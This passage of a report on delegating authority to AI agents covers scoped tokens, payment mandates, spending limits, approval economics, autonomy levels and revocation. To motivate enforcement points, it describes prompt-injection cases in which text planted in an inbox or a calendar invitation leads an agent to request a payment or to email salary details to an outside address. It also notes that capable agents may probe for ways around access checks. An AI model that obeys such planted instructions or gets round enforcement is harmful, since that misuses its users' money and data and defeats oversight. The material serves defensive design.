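|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's own rights | Any | Anything for maintenance | €5,000 |
| Utility's policy for agents | Approved suppliers | Spare parts | €500 |
| Manager's grant to the agent | Approved suppliers | Pump parts | €100 |
| Agent's grant to the sub-agent | One named supplier | Seals | €80 |

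The sub-agent may spend up to €80 on seals from the named supplier, provided the supplier is on the approved list. If the agent granted €800 by mistake, the sub-agent's limit would be €100, because the agent can't pass on more than it has. Security researchers call this narrowing *attenuation*. The formula gives an upper bound, and other conditions, such as an approval for each order, can reduce the rights further.

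Ibrahim and Li build a similar rule into a graph of relationships between people, agents and resources. In their example, Bob may view an engineering folder and delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent can open the folder only if a chain of delegation connects it to someone who may view the folder, and if its current session belongs to the same part of the organisation as the folder. The system checks both conditions at each request, so the agent loses access when the hour ends, the session moves elsewhere or Bob himself loses access.

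Ibrahim and Li distinguish six kinds of delegation, which an institution can partly combine:

| Kind | How the manager could use it |
|---|---|
| Full | The agent may do everything she may do |
| Scoped | The agent may buy only pump parts |
| Conditional | The agent may buy only from inside the utility's network |
| Depth-bounded | The agent may use a sub-agent, which may not use another |
| Temporal | The grant ends on Friday |
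| Group | The grant is valid only if a finance officer agrees to it too |

The intersection rule limits what each principal may do but doesn't preserve what the manager meant. Suppose she asks for seals that are safe for drinking water, and the agent tells the sub-agent only "60 mm seals". The sub-agent can buy the wrong seals without exceeding any limit. Tomašev and colleagues use a term from the study of organisations, *zone of indifference*, for the range of instructions that somebody carries out without questioning them. In a long chain of agents with wide zones, a small misunderstanding passes from one agent to the next. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognise ambiguous requests and query them, which no permission system can make them do.

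### Borrowed accounts and broad tokens

The quickest way to let an agent buy something is to give it the manager's login. The supplier and the bank then see only the manager, so they can apply her own limit of €5,000 but none of the other three. The log also records her as the buyer, whether she or the agent placed the order.

A borrowed login can also hide an agent's limitations. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical doctor whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and gives it the whole patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the rest of the record and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. With information about this limitation, the portal could have prompted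 a person to watch the video.

Shared keys cause a similar problem. An *API key* is a secret string that a program sends to a service to gain access. Anyone who has the string can use it, so the service can't distinguish the intended agent from an intruder who copied the key.

OAuth, the usual standard for connecting applications, is better because the user never hands over her password. She approves the application's request, and it receives an *access token*, a credential that the service accepts in place of her login. The token carries *scopes*, short labels for what it permits. But a scope such as `email.send` doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the task. If the manager's agent holds a token with the scope "payments" and passes it to a sub-agent, the sub-agent gets all the rights that the token gives the agent.

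Surapani and colleagues found this weakness in the documentation of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a commercial platform. When one agent calls another, the permissions come from a role assigned to the calling agent, not from a narrowed share of what the user delegated. The platform checks access on every call and can attribute the call to that role, but not to the human the agent acts for. In a 2026 industry survey that the review cites, only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. Surapani and colleagues treat such figures as indicative only.

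### The confused deputy

The assistant described earlier, which answers a contractor's question through its own broad account, is a confused deputy. Norm Hardy coined the term in 1988, with the example of a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept statistics there. The directory also held the customers' billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which he had no right to change, and the compiler overwrote it.

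The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to that file. The compiler was using its own authority to carry out the user's request. Capabilities, the unforgeable tickets described earlier, would have prevented this, because the user would have had to hand over a ticket for the output file and he had none for the billing file.

AI agents are easy to confuse in this way because they receive instructions and data as the same kind of text. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user's task was read-only. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the instruction, even though the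 sender of the message had no right to make the payment.

On this view, the harm depends on what the agent could do at that moment, and hardly at all on how cleverly the attacker wrote. In the review's second case, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant only has permission to read one week of the calendar, so an enforcement point can block its request for the salary record, and then its attempt to send an email, without anyone having to recognise the invitation as malicious.

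The check is harder if the user asked the assistant to reply to invitations, since sending email is then part of the task. A gateway at the mail service would receive a valid token and an outside address, just as it would for a legitimate reply. To tell the two apart, the system needs a record showing that the address and the request came from the invitation. The review proposes requiring fresh authorisation before an agent that has read untrusted text writes or sends anything. This would be burdensome for the manager, whose agent reads a supplier's web page before every purchase and would have to ask her each time.

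As with Progent, an attack that stays within the limits can still succeed. Hidden text on the supplier's page might cause the sub-agent to pay €79 for a seal that costs €40 elsewhere, and the €80 limit would only cap the loss.

### Identities and tokens for a chain

The agent first needs an identity separate from the user's, so that the bank can apply different rules to each. A name alone is not enough, because an agent can change while its name stays the same. If the utility approved an agent to read calendars and somebody later connected it to a payment tool, the old approval would cover a much more powerful system. Surapani and colleagues recommend requiring a new approval whenever a tool is added, and listing the owner and permitted tools in each agent's record.

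*OAuth Token Exchange*, a standard published in 2020, lets a principal swap one token for another. The purchasing agent sends an authorisation server the token it received on the manager's behalf, along with proof of its own identity. The server returns a new token for the payment service. This token can name the manager as the *subject* and the agent as the *actor*. If the sub-agent makes another exchange, the new token can list both agents.

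However, the standard does not guarantee attenuation, because whether the new rights are narrower than the old ones depends on the server's own policy. It also allows impersonation, where the new token names only the manager. A service that receives the token should base its decision on the subject and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. The list of agents is therefore useful in an investigation, but the authorisation server has to work out the intersection of rights before it issues the token.

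*Rich Authorization Requests*, a standard from 2023, replaces vague scopes with structured details. The sub-agent's request for one payment might contain:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": {
    "currency": "EUR",
    "amount": "80.00"
  },
  "creditorName": "Named seal supplier"
}]
```

A token based on this request could not be used for a €90 payment or to pay another supplier, as long as the payment service checks the details. Both sides also have to agree on what each field means. Surapani and colleagues say the main gap is the lack of a shared vocabulary, since there is no standard for translating "buy seals for pump 2" into fields that every service recognises.

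Some tokens let their holder narrow them without going back to the server. One such token is a *macaroon*. Any holder can add conditions to it, such as "only until 18:00", but nobody can remove them. The agent could add "seals only" before passing the token on. The payment service must still be able to interpret the condition to enforce it.

South and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a proposal with three tokens:

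1. The *user ID token* identifies the manager. It is the same kind of token that people already use to log in to websites.
2. The *agent ID token* identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
3. The *delegation token* authorises the agent to act for the manager. She signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens, so that nobody can attach it to a different agent. It also states the scope and when it expires.

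A service checks all three before it grants access. In the paper's example of buying a flight, a booking service stores the credit card and enforces a spending limit. Putting the card number in the agent's prompt and asking the agent to respect a budget would have the same weakness as any other instruction in a prompt.

South and colleagues consider natural language too imprecise to serve as the only limit, because a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different places. They suggest that a language model translate the user's wishes into formal rules for the user to review. A user might write that an agent may edit the folders for one project but not the financial ones, and the model would list the actual folders. They prefer rules about resources to rules about tasks, since a computer can list folders and accounts much more easily than everything that "prepare the report"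 might involve.

The paper proposes a design but reports no experiment, and it leaves the reliability of the translation to future work. Surapani and colleagues warn, as critics of Progent did, that manipulated text could lead the model to draft overly permissive rules. The manager's review is meant to catch such rules, but it can only do so if she reads them.

Standards for the whole chain are still unfinished. As of August 2026, according to the review, the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol covered the connection between an application and a tool server, but not what happens when one agent passes work to another. A draft called AI Agent Authentication and Authorization addresses more of the chain, but it was an individual submission that no working group of the internet's main standards body had adopted.

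### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still deciding what to do about agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project to apply existing identity standards to AI agents. NIST (2026) invited comments on the paper from February until 2 April. The agency asked how organisations use agents, which standards they rely on, how to identify and audit agents, and how to prevent and limit prompt injection.

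The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk by Galluzzo (2026), one of the paper's four authors. The entry dates the talk 10 November and describes a demonstration project as "planned". The project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, calls the project "potential" and lists its status as soliciting comments. (The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the paper uses "AI".) NIST has released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis, so utilities do not yet have an official guideline to follow.

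The comments also led to a NIST post on current identity practices that are risky for agents. NIST considers many of these to be the same problems that have troubled identity management for decades. The borrowed login and the shared key fit that description, since both were bad practice long before AI agents used them.

### Reading an account and starting a payment

Agents are increasingly able to act as well as read. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, estimated that tools that change something outside the model rose from 27% of agents' tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The estimate relies on downloads, which don't show how often anyone ran a tool. Most of these tools do moderately consequential work, such as editing files, but Stein identifies financial transactions as a fast-growing and potentially high-stakes area.

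European payment law already separates reading from acting. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, defines two services that an outside company can provide on a customer's bank account:

| | Account information service | Payment initiation service |
|---|---|---|
| What it may do | Read the accounts that the customer has designated | Start a payment at the customer's request |
| Main restrictions | It may use the data only for the service the customer asked for | It may not hold the customer's money, or change the amount or the payee |
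| Entry requirement | Registration | Full authorisation, with at least €50,000 of initial capital |

An account information service has a view right and a use right limited to a particular purpose. A budgeting app, for example, may read transactions to show where the money went, but may not use them to sell insurance. A payment initiation service has an execute right. It may request only the data it needs to start the payment, so it does not automatically get the customer's transaction history. The law therefore treats viewing and executing as separate rights and sets stricter requirements for executing payments.

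For most online payments, the bank must also authenticate the customer and tie that authentication to the exact amount and payee. Changing either one invalidates the authentication, much as a mismatched fingerprint invalidates an approval record.

The directive regulates companies and has no provisions specific to AI agents. A business that offered customers an agent to start payments from their bank accounts would probably need the same authorisation as any other payment initiation service. The case is harder when a customer gives her own banking password to an agent on her laptop, because the agent's actions then look to the bank like the customer's own.

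In November 2025 the European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on a new regulation and directive to replace these rules. The European Commission's 2023 proposal kept the two services separate and added a dashboard where customers could see the permissions they had given. The 2015 directive continues to apply until the new rules take effect, so a company planning a service has to check both.

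### Signed mandates for agents

A bank that receives an ordinary card payment can't easily tell whether a person or an agent chose the goods. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, which records this in *mandates*, digital documents that carry a cryptographic signature. The first version has three:

| Mandate | What it contains | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Intent mandate | The conditions for a purchase, such as the goods, a price limit and an expiry time | The user authorised the agent to buy on these conditions |
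| Cart mandate | The exact goods, price and payee | The merchant offered this purchase and, if the user signed too, she accepted it |
| Payment mandate | Payment details, whether an agent took part and whether the user was present | The payment belongs to a particular purchase, and the bank knows how it came about |

If the manager is at her desk, the agent can show her the finished cart, which the merchant has signed to commit to the price. She signs it to accept, approving one specified action. If she will be away, she signs an intent mandate beforehand, for instance "seals for pump 2, at most €80, until Friday", and the agent completes the purchase without her. This delegation leaves more room for error, because somebody has to judge whether a particular cart meets her conditions. A price of €85 clearly doesn't, but it is less obvious whether a set of seals and gaskets counts as "seals".

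The signatures are most useful in a dispute. If the manager denies that she ordered 40 seals, the merchant can produce the cart with her signature. But a signature proves only that somebody used her key. Surapani and colleagues distinguish this from proof that a person understood and intended the particular effect. They regard that second kind of proof as an open problem, and more cryptography would not solve it.

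The three mandates also don't record the agent's total spending. A valid signature on Thursday's purchase doesn't show what the agent spent on Monday, so somebody has to keep a running total.

### Limits on totals

Suppose the manager limits her agent to €100 a payment. Ten payments of €100 each are within the limit, and the agent has spent €1,000. If she adds a total of €300, the payment service permits a payment *p* only if

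*p* ≤ 100 and *S* + *p* ≤ 300,

where *S* is what the agent has already spent. The first three payments bring *S* to €300, and the service refuses the fourth.

European rules already use a limit of this kind. A bank may skip strong authentication for an online payment of up to €30 if the earlier payments since it was last applied total no more than €100 or number no more than five. A thief with a stolen card can make a few small purchases before the bank has to ask for proof of identity.

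The intersection rule can't enforce a total by itself, for the same reason that the two purchasing agents described earlier could buy two items. If an agent gives three sub-agents a copy of its own €300 grant, they can spend €900 between them. A budget therefore has to be divided, whereas a right to view a file can be copied without using it up. When the agent passes €80 to a sub-agent, its own allowance should fall to €220.

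The utility could divide the budget in advance and give each sub-agent €100. Total spending then stays within the budget even if the sub-agents never communicate, but a sub-agent that needs €150 for two orders will run out while another has money left over.

A shared ledger avoids this waste. Each sub-agent reserves an amount before it pays, as in the shared allowance for pumping time described earlier. The ledger also needs rules for payments whose outcome is unknown. If the supplier's system times out, the reserved €80 may already have left the account, and releasing the reservation too early could let the agents spend the money twice. Sub-agents that lose contact with the ledger have to stop buying or risk exceeding the total.

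A limit on total spending is hardest to enforce when no single component has a record of every payment. One sub-agent might pay by card and another by bank transfer, through two companies that don't share records. A sub-agent might also sign up for a service at €20 a month, which adds only €20 to the total today but costs €240 over a year.

Surapani and colleagues rate existing systems poorly on a closely related requirement, which they call *aggregation bounds*. They assessed ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements. Eight families had no coverage of aggregation bounds, and the other two, information-flow control and tokens that record where data came from, had only partial coverage. It was the only requirement on which no family did better than partial. By contrast, capability systems such as macaroons got the top rating for attenuation, within the scope they were designed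 for. The review also found no coverage of aggregation bounds in the three complete arrangements it examined, which were a tool server with OAuth, Amazon's platform, and an illustrative workflow between two organisations.

Two authors assigned the ratings, based on 89 sources, so a system nobody has written about would not appear. The requirement also covers the total information an agent gathers, for example when it combines a calendar, a location and an inbox to infer something that none of them reveals alone. It applies to spending only by analogy, and money is the easier case because sums can be added, whereas nobody can say in general how much two harmless facts reveal together.

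For the seals, the utility could therefore put €300 in a separate account that can't be overdrawn, and let the agents pay only from there. The bank would refuse the fourth payment of €100, however many sub-agents there were and whatever their tokens permitted. The arrangement would fail if a supplier let the agents buy on credit, so the utility would have to tell its suppliers not to.

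## Deciding how much authority to grant, and taking it back

The water utility's AI agent is still only allowed to propose changes to the pump's speed, and an operator decides on each one. After a year of sensible proposals, somebody will ask whether the agent could make the smaller changes itself. The utility needs a way to decide this for each kind of change, and a way to withdraw the right if the decision turns out to be wrong.

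### Grounds for an execute right

The decision should start with the size of the possible harm. Ten minutes at 65% instead of 60% wastes a little electricity, while an overfilled reservoir can flood a street. The utility should count the harm to people in that street as well as its own costs, because much of the damage would not appear in its accounts.

Reversibility matters because the relevant harm is what remains after the utility has undone the action. An operator can correct a wrong pump speed within a minute, but she can't recall a false warning about contaminated water once 40,000 customers have read it.

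A good record also helps, but only if it comes from the setting where the agent will act. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates two questions about a piece of evidence *e*, such as a test report. It is *valid* at time *t* if it is genuine and hasn't expired. It is *applicable* if the conditions under which someone obtained it still hold in the current state *X*<sub>t</sub>, which covers both the agent and its surroundings. Of all the evidence available, *E*<sub>t</sub>, only the part that passes both tests can support a grant:

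*E*<sub>t</sub>* = {*e* ∈ *E*<sub>t</sub> : Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*<sub>t</sub>)}.

A report on how the agent ran the pump through a wet spring may not apply in a drought, even though the report is still accurate. It also may not apply if the utility replaces the language model inside the agent, even if the new model scores higher on every benchmark, because nobody has yet tested that model at this reservoir.

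Finally, a person must have time to act. If the water is at 4.2 m and rising by 0.03 m a minute, it will reach the 4.5 m limit in ten minutes. Requiring approval won't protect against this if operators usually take fifteen minutes to respond. The utility could let the agent lower the speed without approval but still require approval to raise it. It would have to set a minimum speed so that the hospital keeps its water.

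### A rule for requiring approval

Approval is worth having if the harm it prevents, on average, exceeds the cost of the review. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is wrong, *h* the harm if it goes ahead, *c* the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer catches, and *k* the cost of one review. Without review, the expected harm is *ph*. With review, it falls to *ph*(1 − *c*), but the utility also pays *k*. It should therefore require approval when

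*p* × *h* × *c* > *k*.

Suppose that one proposal in 200 is wrong (*p* = 0.5%), reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones, and a review costs €40 of staff time:

| Harm if wrong | Harm that review prevents, on average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| €200,000 | 0.005 × €200,000 × 0.8 = €800 | Require approval |
| €10,000 | €40 | Break-even |
| €2,000 | €8 | Approval costs more than it saves |

The result depends heavily on *c*, and 80% may be too high. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and approval fatigue may explain part of that. With *c* at 13.6%, the break-even point rises from €10,000 to about €59,000.

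The worse the reviewers are, the more actions this rule exempts from review. For an action that could cause €50,000 of harm, poor review prevents only €34 on average, so it isn't worth its €40 cost. But each such action still has an expected harm of €250. If the action saves €15 of electricity, the utility shouldn't let the agent take it, with or without approval. The rule only compares review with no review, so the utility also has to compare the expected harm with the benefit.

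Reviewers also reject some good proposals. If they reject 10% of these, and each rejection costs the utility €500, that adds about €50 to the average cost of a review. The break-even point for the original reviewers then rises from €10,000 to about €22,400.

### What the rule leaves out

For a new agent, nobody knows *p*. After *n* independent trials without an error, the true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 100 faultless proposals, *p* could still be 3%. At that rate, review prevents an average loss of €48 per proposal when the potential harm is €2,000, so the utility should still require approval. After 600 faultless proposals, the upper bound falls to 0.5% and the average loss prevented to €8. The utility can therefore review almost everything at first and relax review later, provided that somebody checks how each proposal turned out.

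An agent's good record is weak evidence of how it will respond to a deliberate attack. Somebody who plants an instruction in the maintenance log can choose the moment and the action, so the agent's past error rate doesn't predict what it will do then.

*Rare catastrophes* are a harder problem. Suppose a command has a one-in-two-million chance of causing a €50 million flood. Under the rule, review is worth €20, so the command goes through. To confirm a chance that small, the utility would need about six million trials without an error, more than any pump could provide. The rule also treats one €50 million loss as equal to 25,000 losses of €2,000. A utility can absorb the small losses over the years, but the large one might bankrupt it, and money cannot make up for deaths. Some actions, such as disabling the float switch, should therefore be excluded from the calculation, however low the estimate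 of *p*.

*Correlated errors* can make the rule fail even when each action is minor. Stein points out that many agents run on the same underlying models, so one faulty update could make them all fail at once. Suppose the utility has 50 pumping stations, each with a 0.5% chance of a €2,000 error on a given evening. The expected loss is €500 whether the stations fail independently or together. But if they share a fault, all 50 would fail on about one evening in 200, which would practically never happen if they failed independently. The damage could then be far more than 50 times €2,000, because no neighbouring reservoir could supply the affected districts and there wouldn't be enough repair crews.

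The agent and its reviewer can also make the same error. If a level sensor has drifted, the operator sees the same wrong figure that misled the agent. She catches 80% of ordinary mistakes but may catch almost none of this kind.

The rule is still useful for sorting routine actions, as long as the utility applies it to a whole evening's schedule as well as to each command. Otherwise an agent could split one risky action into 20 small ones and avoid review.

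### Levels of autonomy

Many organisations prefer to assign a level. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out one such scheme in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024). It has three levels, each with two parts:

| EASA level | What the AI system does | Authority of the person using it | At the water utility |
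|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full | Estimates the water level |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | Recommends 75% |
| 2A | Decides and acts under a person's direction | Full | Changes the speed as the operator directs |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | Changes the speed while the operator watches |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as a safeguard | Only after an alert | Runs the pump and calls the operator if something goes wrong |
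| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None | Runs the pump with no operator |

The 2024 paper gives guidance only for levels 1 and 2. The line between viewing or using a representation and executing it falls between levels 1B and 2A. The scheme is more detailed than the three rights about how closely a person watches, but less detailed about who may see the output.

An agent's level in Shajari's scheme can change during the day, whereas EASA's levels describe the role for which engineers design a system. Shajari's level is one of 11 parts of an agent's authority, which also include permitted actions, value limits, delegation rights and the need for approval. At level A1, an agent may analyse and make limited proposals but can't execute them, which resembles EASA's 1B. At A3, the agent in Shajari's trading tests could place live orders itself.

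In one test, the person the agent traded for had set a ceiling of $30,000 an order. Under normal market conditions, the policy let the agent trade at A3 with live orders of up to $10,000. The market then moved into conditions that earlier evaluations hadn't covered. The agent's level fell to A1, its maximum order fell to $1,000 and it lost the right to trade live, although its model, prompt, tools and credentials hadn't changed. When the market returned to normal, the system restored the earlier authority.

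A second policy, applied to the same evidence, kept the agent at A3, with live orders of up to $5,000. The level therefore depended both on the evidence and on somebody's decision about how much risk to accept, which differed between the two policies.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer. They argue that developers can choose an agent's level deliberately instead of letting it rise with the agent's abilities. The utility could therefore give a very capable agent a low level, or give one agent different levels for different tasks.

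A level is convenient in conversation but too vague for an access rule. "Level 2B" doesn't specify the 80%, the 60 minutes or the pump, so the utility would still need the operating limits. The same label can also mean different things in different schemes. Shajari's A1 permits no execution, whereas A1 in the robot scheme described next means "assisted execution", so a contract that promises "A1" has to name the scheme.

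### Capability and permission

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, a proposal for governing robots, argue that a successful demonstration is not enough reason to let a system do the task for real. It shows that a robot is capable of the task, but permission also depends on where the robot works, who is nearby and who supervises it. In their example, a care-home resident asks a robot for insulin. The robot may be able to fetch it, but it should decline, call a nurse and record the request.

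One proposal is to use three separate checks: tests of the AI model, independent certification of the whole robot, and authorisation of one robot for one kind of task at one site. A robot could then be allowed to work alone in a warehouse but need supervision in a care home. Experience in an institution wouldn't count towards permission to work in a private household.

Eide and Holt draw their evidence that capability tests alone are inadequate from a 2025 Google DeepMind benchmark. Every leading model had a violation rate of at least 30% when it had to respect the physical limits of a particular robot. Developers have since replaced all three models that Eide and Holt name, so the figure explains why the pair wanted further checks but does not measure how current models perform.

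#### Earning the next level

In the worked example, a robot that delivers meals in a care home starts with supervised autonomy. To earn "conditional autonomy", the next level up, it needs:

- at least 400 supervised hours on that task at that site
- no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours
- the correct fallback procedure in at least 98% of cases
- no unresolved incident that involved a minor injury, a near miss or anything worse

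These conditions are a useful model for the pump, because they rely on a record from the place where the agent will work. But the hours are too few for the intervention rate. A limit of 0.25 per 100 hours means one intervention in 400 hours. Consider a robot whose true rate is twice the limit, so that it would average two interventions in that time. If interventions occur independently, the chance of seeing none or one is

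e<sup>−2</sup>(1 + 2) ≈ 41%.

Two in five such robots would therefore meet this condition after the minimum period. Even a robot at four times the limit would meet it about 9% of the time. Four thousand hours would separate good robots from bad ones far better, but few care homes would supervise a meal trolley for that long.

Eide and Holt describe the thresholds as informed proposals, not values that testing has shown to be best. Their paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and Wybe Labs, the company behind it, also proposes two of the three checks.

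#### How far the distinction goes

The basic claim is right, but it is less new than Eide and Holt suggest when they write that no existing framework has put it into practice. In 1971, Lampson's access matrix recorded what a program was allowed to do, regardless of what it was able to do.

Capability still matters to permission because it is evidence about *p*. An institution that ignored it would withhold rights from reliable agents and lose the benefit. Capability also affects how strong the enforcement has to be. A simple controller that lacks permission to reach another pump won't look for a way around the gateway, but an agent that can find flaws in software might, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Withholding permission from a capable agent protects the utility only if the agent can't get past the enforcement point.

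### Google's data-centre cooling

Google first took advice from an AI system on cooling its data centres, and later let the system act. Cooling uses a great deal of electricity, and the pumps, chillers and cooling towers affect each other in complicated ways. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (2016) reported that models from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40% in a trial. At this stage, the system recommended settings, and human operators checked and applied them.

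The operators found that this took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes how Google had given the system direct control by 2018. Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the settings that should use the least energy within the safety constraints. It sent these to the data centre, where the local control system checked them again before applying them.

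Reviewing a decision every five minutes would mean 288 reviews a day. At the water utility's €40 each, that would cost €11,520, so approval of every change was never going to be practical. Google relied on other safeguards:

- The system estimated its own uncertainty and discarded actions in which it had low confidence.
- Operators set the safety limits, and both the AI system and the local controls checked each action against them.
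- The local controls could take over with ordinary rules if the AI system failed or lost contact.
- Operators could leave AI control at any time.

Google also accepted smaller savings to keep the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed. The savings grew from 12% at launch to around 30% after about nine months, as the system gathered more data. Google reported both the 40% and the 30%, but they come from different tests, so comparing them doesn't show that advice saved more than control.

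Luo, Paduraru and colleagues later tested the approach outside Google's data centres. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they reported savings of about 9% and 13% at two commercial sites, so another building's owner shouldn't expect 30%.

The water utility could copy the sequence and the safeguards, but cooling is a favourable case. Temperatures usually change slowly enough for a fallback to work, a wrong setting is mostly reversible, and sensors soon show whether the last decision was good. When an agent approves loans, a mistake may not become apparent for years.

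### What people grant in practice

In the study for the UK AI Security Institute described earlier, Stein's figure for the rise in action tools, from 27% to 65% of use, depends on how he measured use. He collected 73,338 possible tool servers from GitHub and Smithery, where developers publish them, and filtered these down to 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A language model then classified each tool as a *perception* tool, which reads data, a *reasoning* tool, which analyses it, or an *action* tool, which changes something outside the model. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

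Stein estimated use from monthly downloads, which were available for only 3,854 of the servers. Downloads measure installations rather than calls, and the estimate assumes that each installation of a server represents one use of every tool on it. It also misses tools that run on remote servers or that companies keep private.

Subject to those reservations, action tools made up 36% of the tools that developers published but 65% of downloads over the whole period. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and nearly all downloads of servers with such tools included the ability to act. General-purpose tools are harder to govern than a tool that only transfers money, because a browser can be used for almost anything.

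The study measures what agents could do if their owners allowed it. An agent may have a payment tool and still need approval for each payment. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring permission. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public interface, and its model Claude classified each one:

| Finding | Share of tool calls |
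|---|---|
| The agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% |
| A person appeared to be involved in some way | 73% |
| The action appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |

Even 0.8% of this sample is about 8,000 calls. The figure for human involvement is probably too high because Claude sometimes reported a person where there was none, so Anthropic treats it as an upper bound. But some customers may have had checks that weren't visible in the data. Some calls were probably tests with no real effect, and tasks that need many calls count for more than short ones.

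People were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones. Step-by-step approval becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps, and experienced users may also hand over more of the complex work.

Data from Claude Code fit the second explanation. New users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it works.

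In its study, Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action an AI agent takes, and should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. Anthropic sells the agents, so it benefits from fewer required approvals. The advice also suits software better than equipment such as pumps, because a programmer can usually test a change and undo it before it affects anyone. The study covers late 2025 and early 2026, before Anthropic made automatic approval the default in Claude Code.

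### Ending a grant

Suppose that the utility gives its agent the right to change the speed by up to five percentage points without approval. It can end that right in several ways:

| Method | What happens | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The right ends on a set date unless somebody renews it | Anything the agent does before then |
| Suspension | The agent can't start anything new until somebody restores the right | A run that has already started |
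| Revocation | The right ends for good, and the agent would need a new grant | Access at services that don't check for revoked credentials |
| Emergency stop | The equipment goes to a safe state | The agent's permission, so it might start the pump again |

Expiry is the most dependable way to take authority back, because it works even if everyone forgets about the agent. If a right lasts 90 days, somebody also has to look at the agent's record four times a year to renew it. The person who renews it should see the agent's errors and interventions, or they will start renewing it without reviewing it.

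An emergency stop has to work when the rest of the system fails, so it shouldn't depend on the network or on the server that holds the rules. Many people should be able to press it, but only a few should be able to restart the pump afterwards. Whoever presses it should also suspend the agent's right, or the agent's next command could undo the stop.

Delegation makes withdrawal slower. If the utility revokes its purchasing agent's right to spend, the sub-agents may still hold valid tokens. A supplier that checks only a token's expiry time will accept it until then, which could be up to an hour later for a 60-minute token or five minutes for a five-minute one. Short-lived tokens limit the delay but need more frequent renewal, and the agents stop working if the server that issues the tokens fails.

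#### Automatic withdrawal and restoration

Eide and Holt propose a scheme that withdraws a robot's authority automatically. A minor injury or near miss suspends the robot's grant. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it and triggers a compulsory report. If the robot's performance falls below the required standard, its grant is suspended and it drops one level of autonomy. Automatic withdrawal spares managers an awkward decision that they may be slow to make after a year of promoting the robot.

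Automatic restoration carries more risk. In Shajari's trading test, authority returned as soon as the market returned to normal. At the reservoir, a rule might withdraw the agent's right when the water rises above 4.2 m and restore it when the water falls below that level. If the water hovered around 4.2 m, the right could switch on and off repeatedly. The utility could restore the right only below 3.9 m, or require the operator to find out why the level rose before restoring it. The second option is slower but would reveal a faulty sensor.

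### Approvals already in the queue

An approval can outlast the authority it depended on. In an example from OWASP, an agent gets approval for a series of purchases. The user's spending limit then falls, but the agent continues under the old approval. OWASP calls this *workflow authorisation drift*.

Shajari proposes a version number for the agent's authority, which he calls an *epoch*. It increases by one whenever the authority expands or shrinks, and every approval carries the number current at the time. In his illustration, a trading system approves an order under version 41 and queues it. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, and the version becomes 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the enforcement point compares the numbers and rejects it. The agent can ask again, but the order needs a complete new decision under version 42.

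In this example, the policy stayed the same but produced a smaller limit because the evidence had changed. The "policy version: 12" line in the approval record for the water utility's pump wouldn't reveal such a change, so the record also needs the version of the agent's authority. Besides the conditions for the fingerprint, the deadline and single use, the gateway needs a fourth, *v* = *V*<sub>t</sub>, where *v* is the authority version in the record and *V*<sub>t</sub> is the current one.

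Shajari tested this with a simpler case than the queue. The test system approved an order under version 1, then reduced the agent's authority, which created version 2. It then presented the old order directly to a gateway in front of a simulated broker. The gateway rejected the order, and nothing reached the broker. In a control test, changing a dashboard's colour theme did not change the version, and the earlier approval still worked. The tests ran entirely in software and covered only trading, so they show that the mechanism works as designed but not how it would perform with a real broker or a pump.

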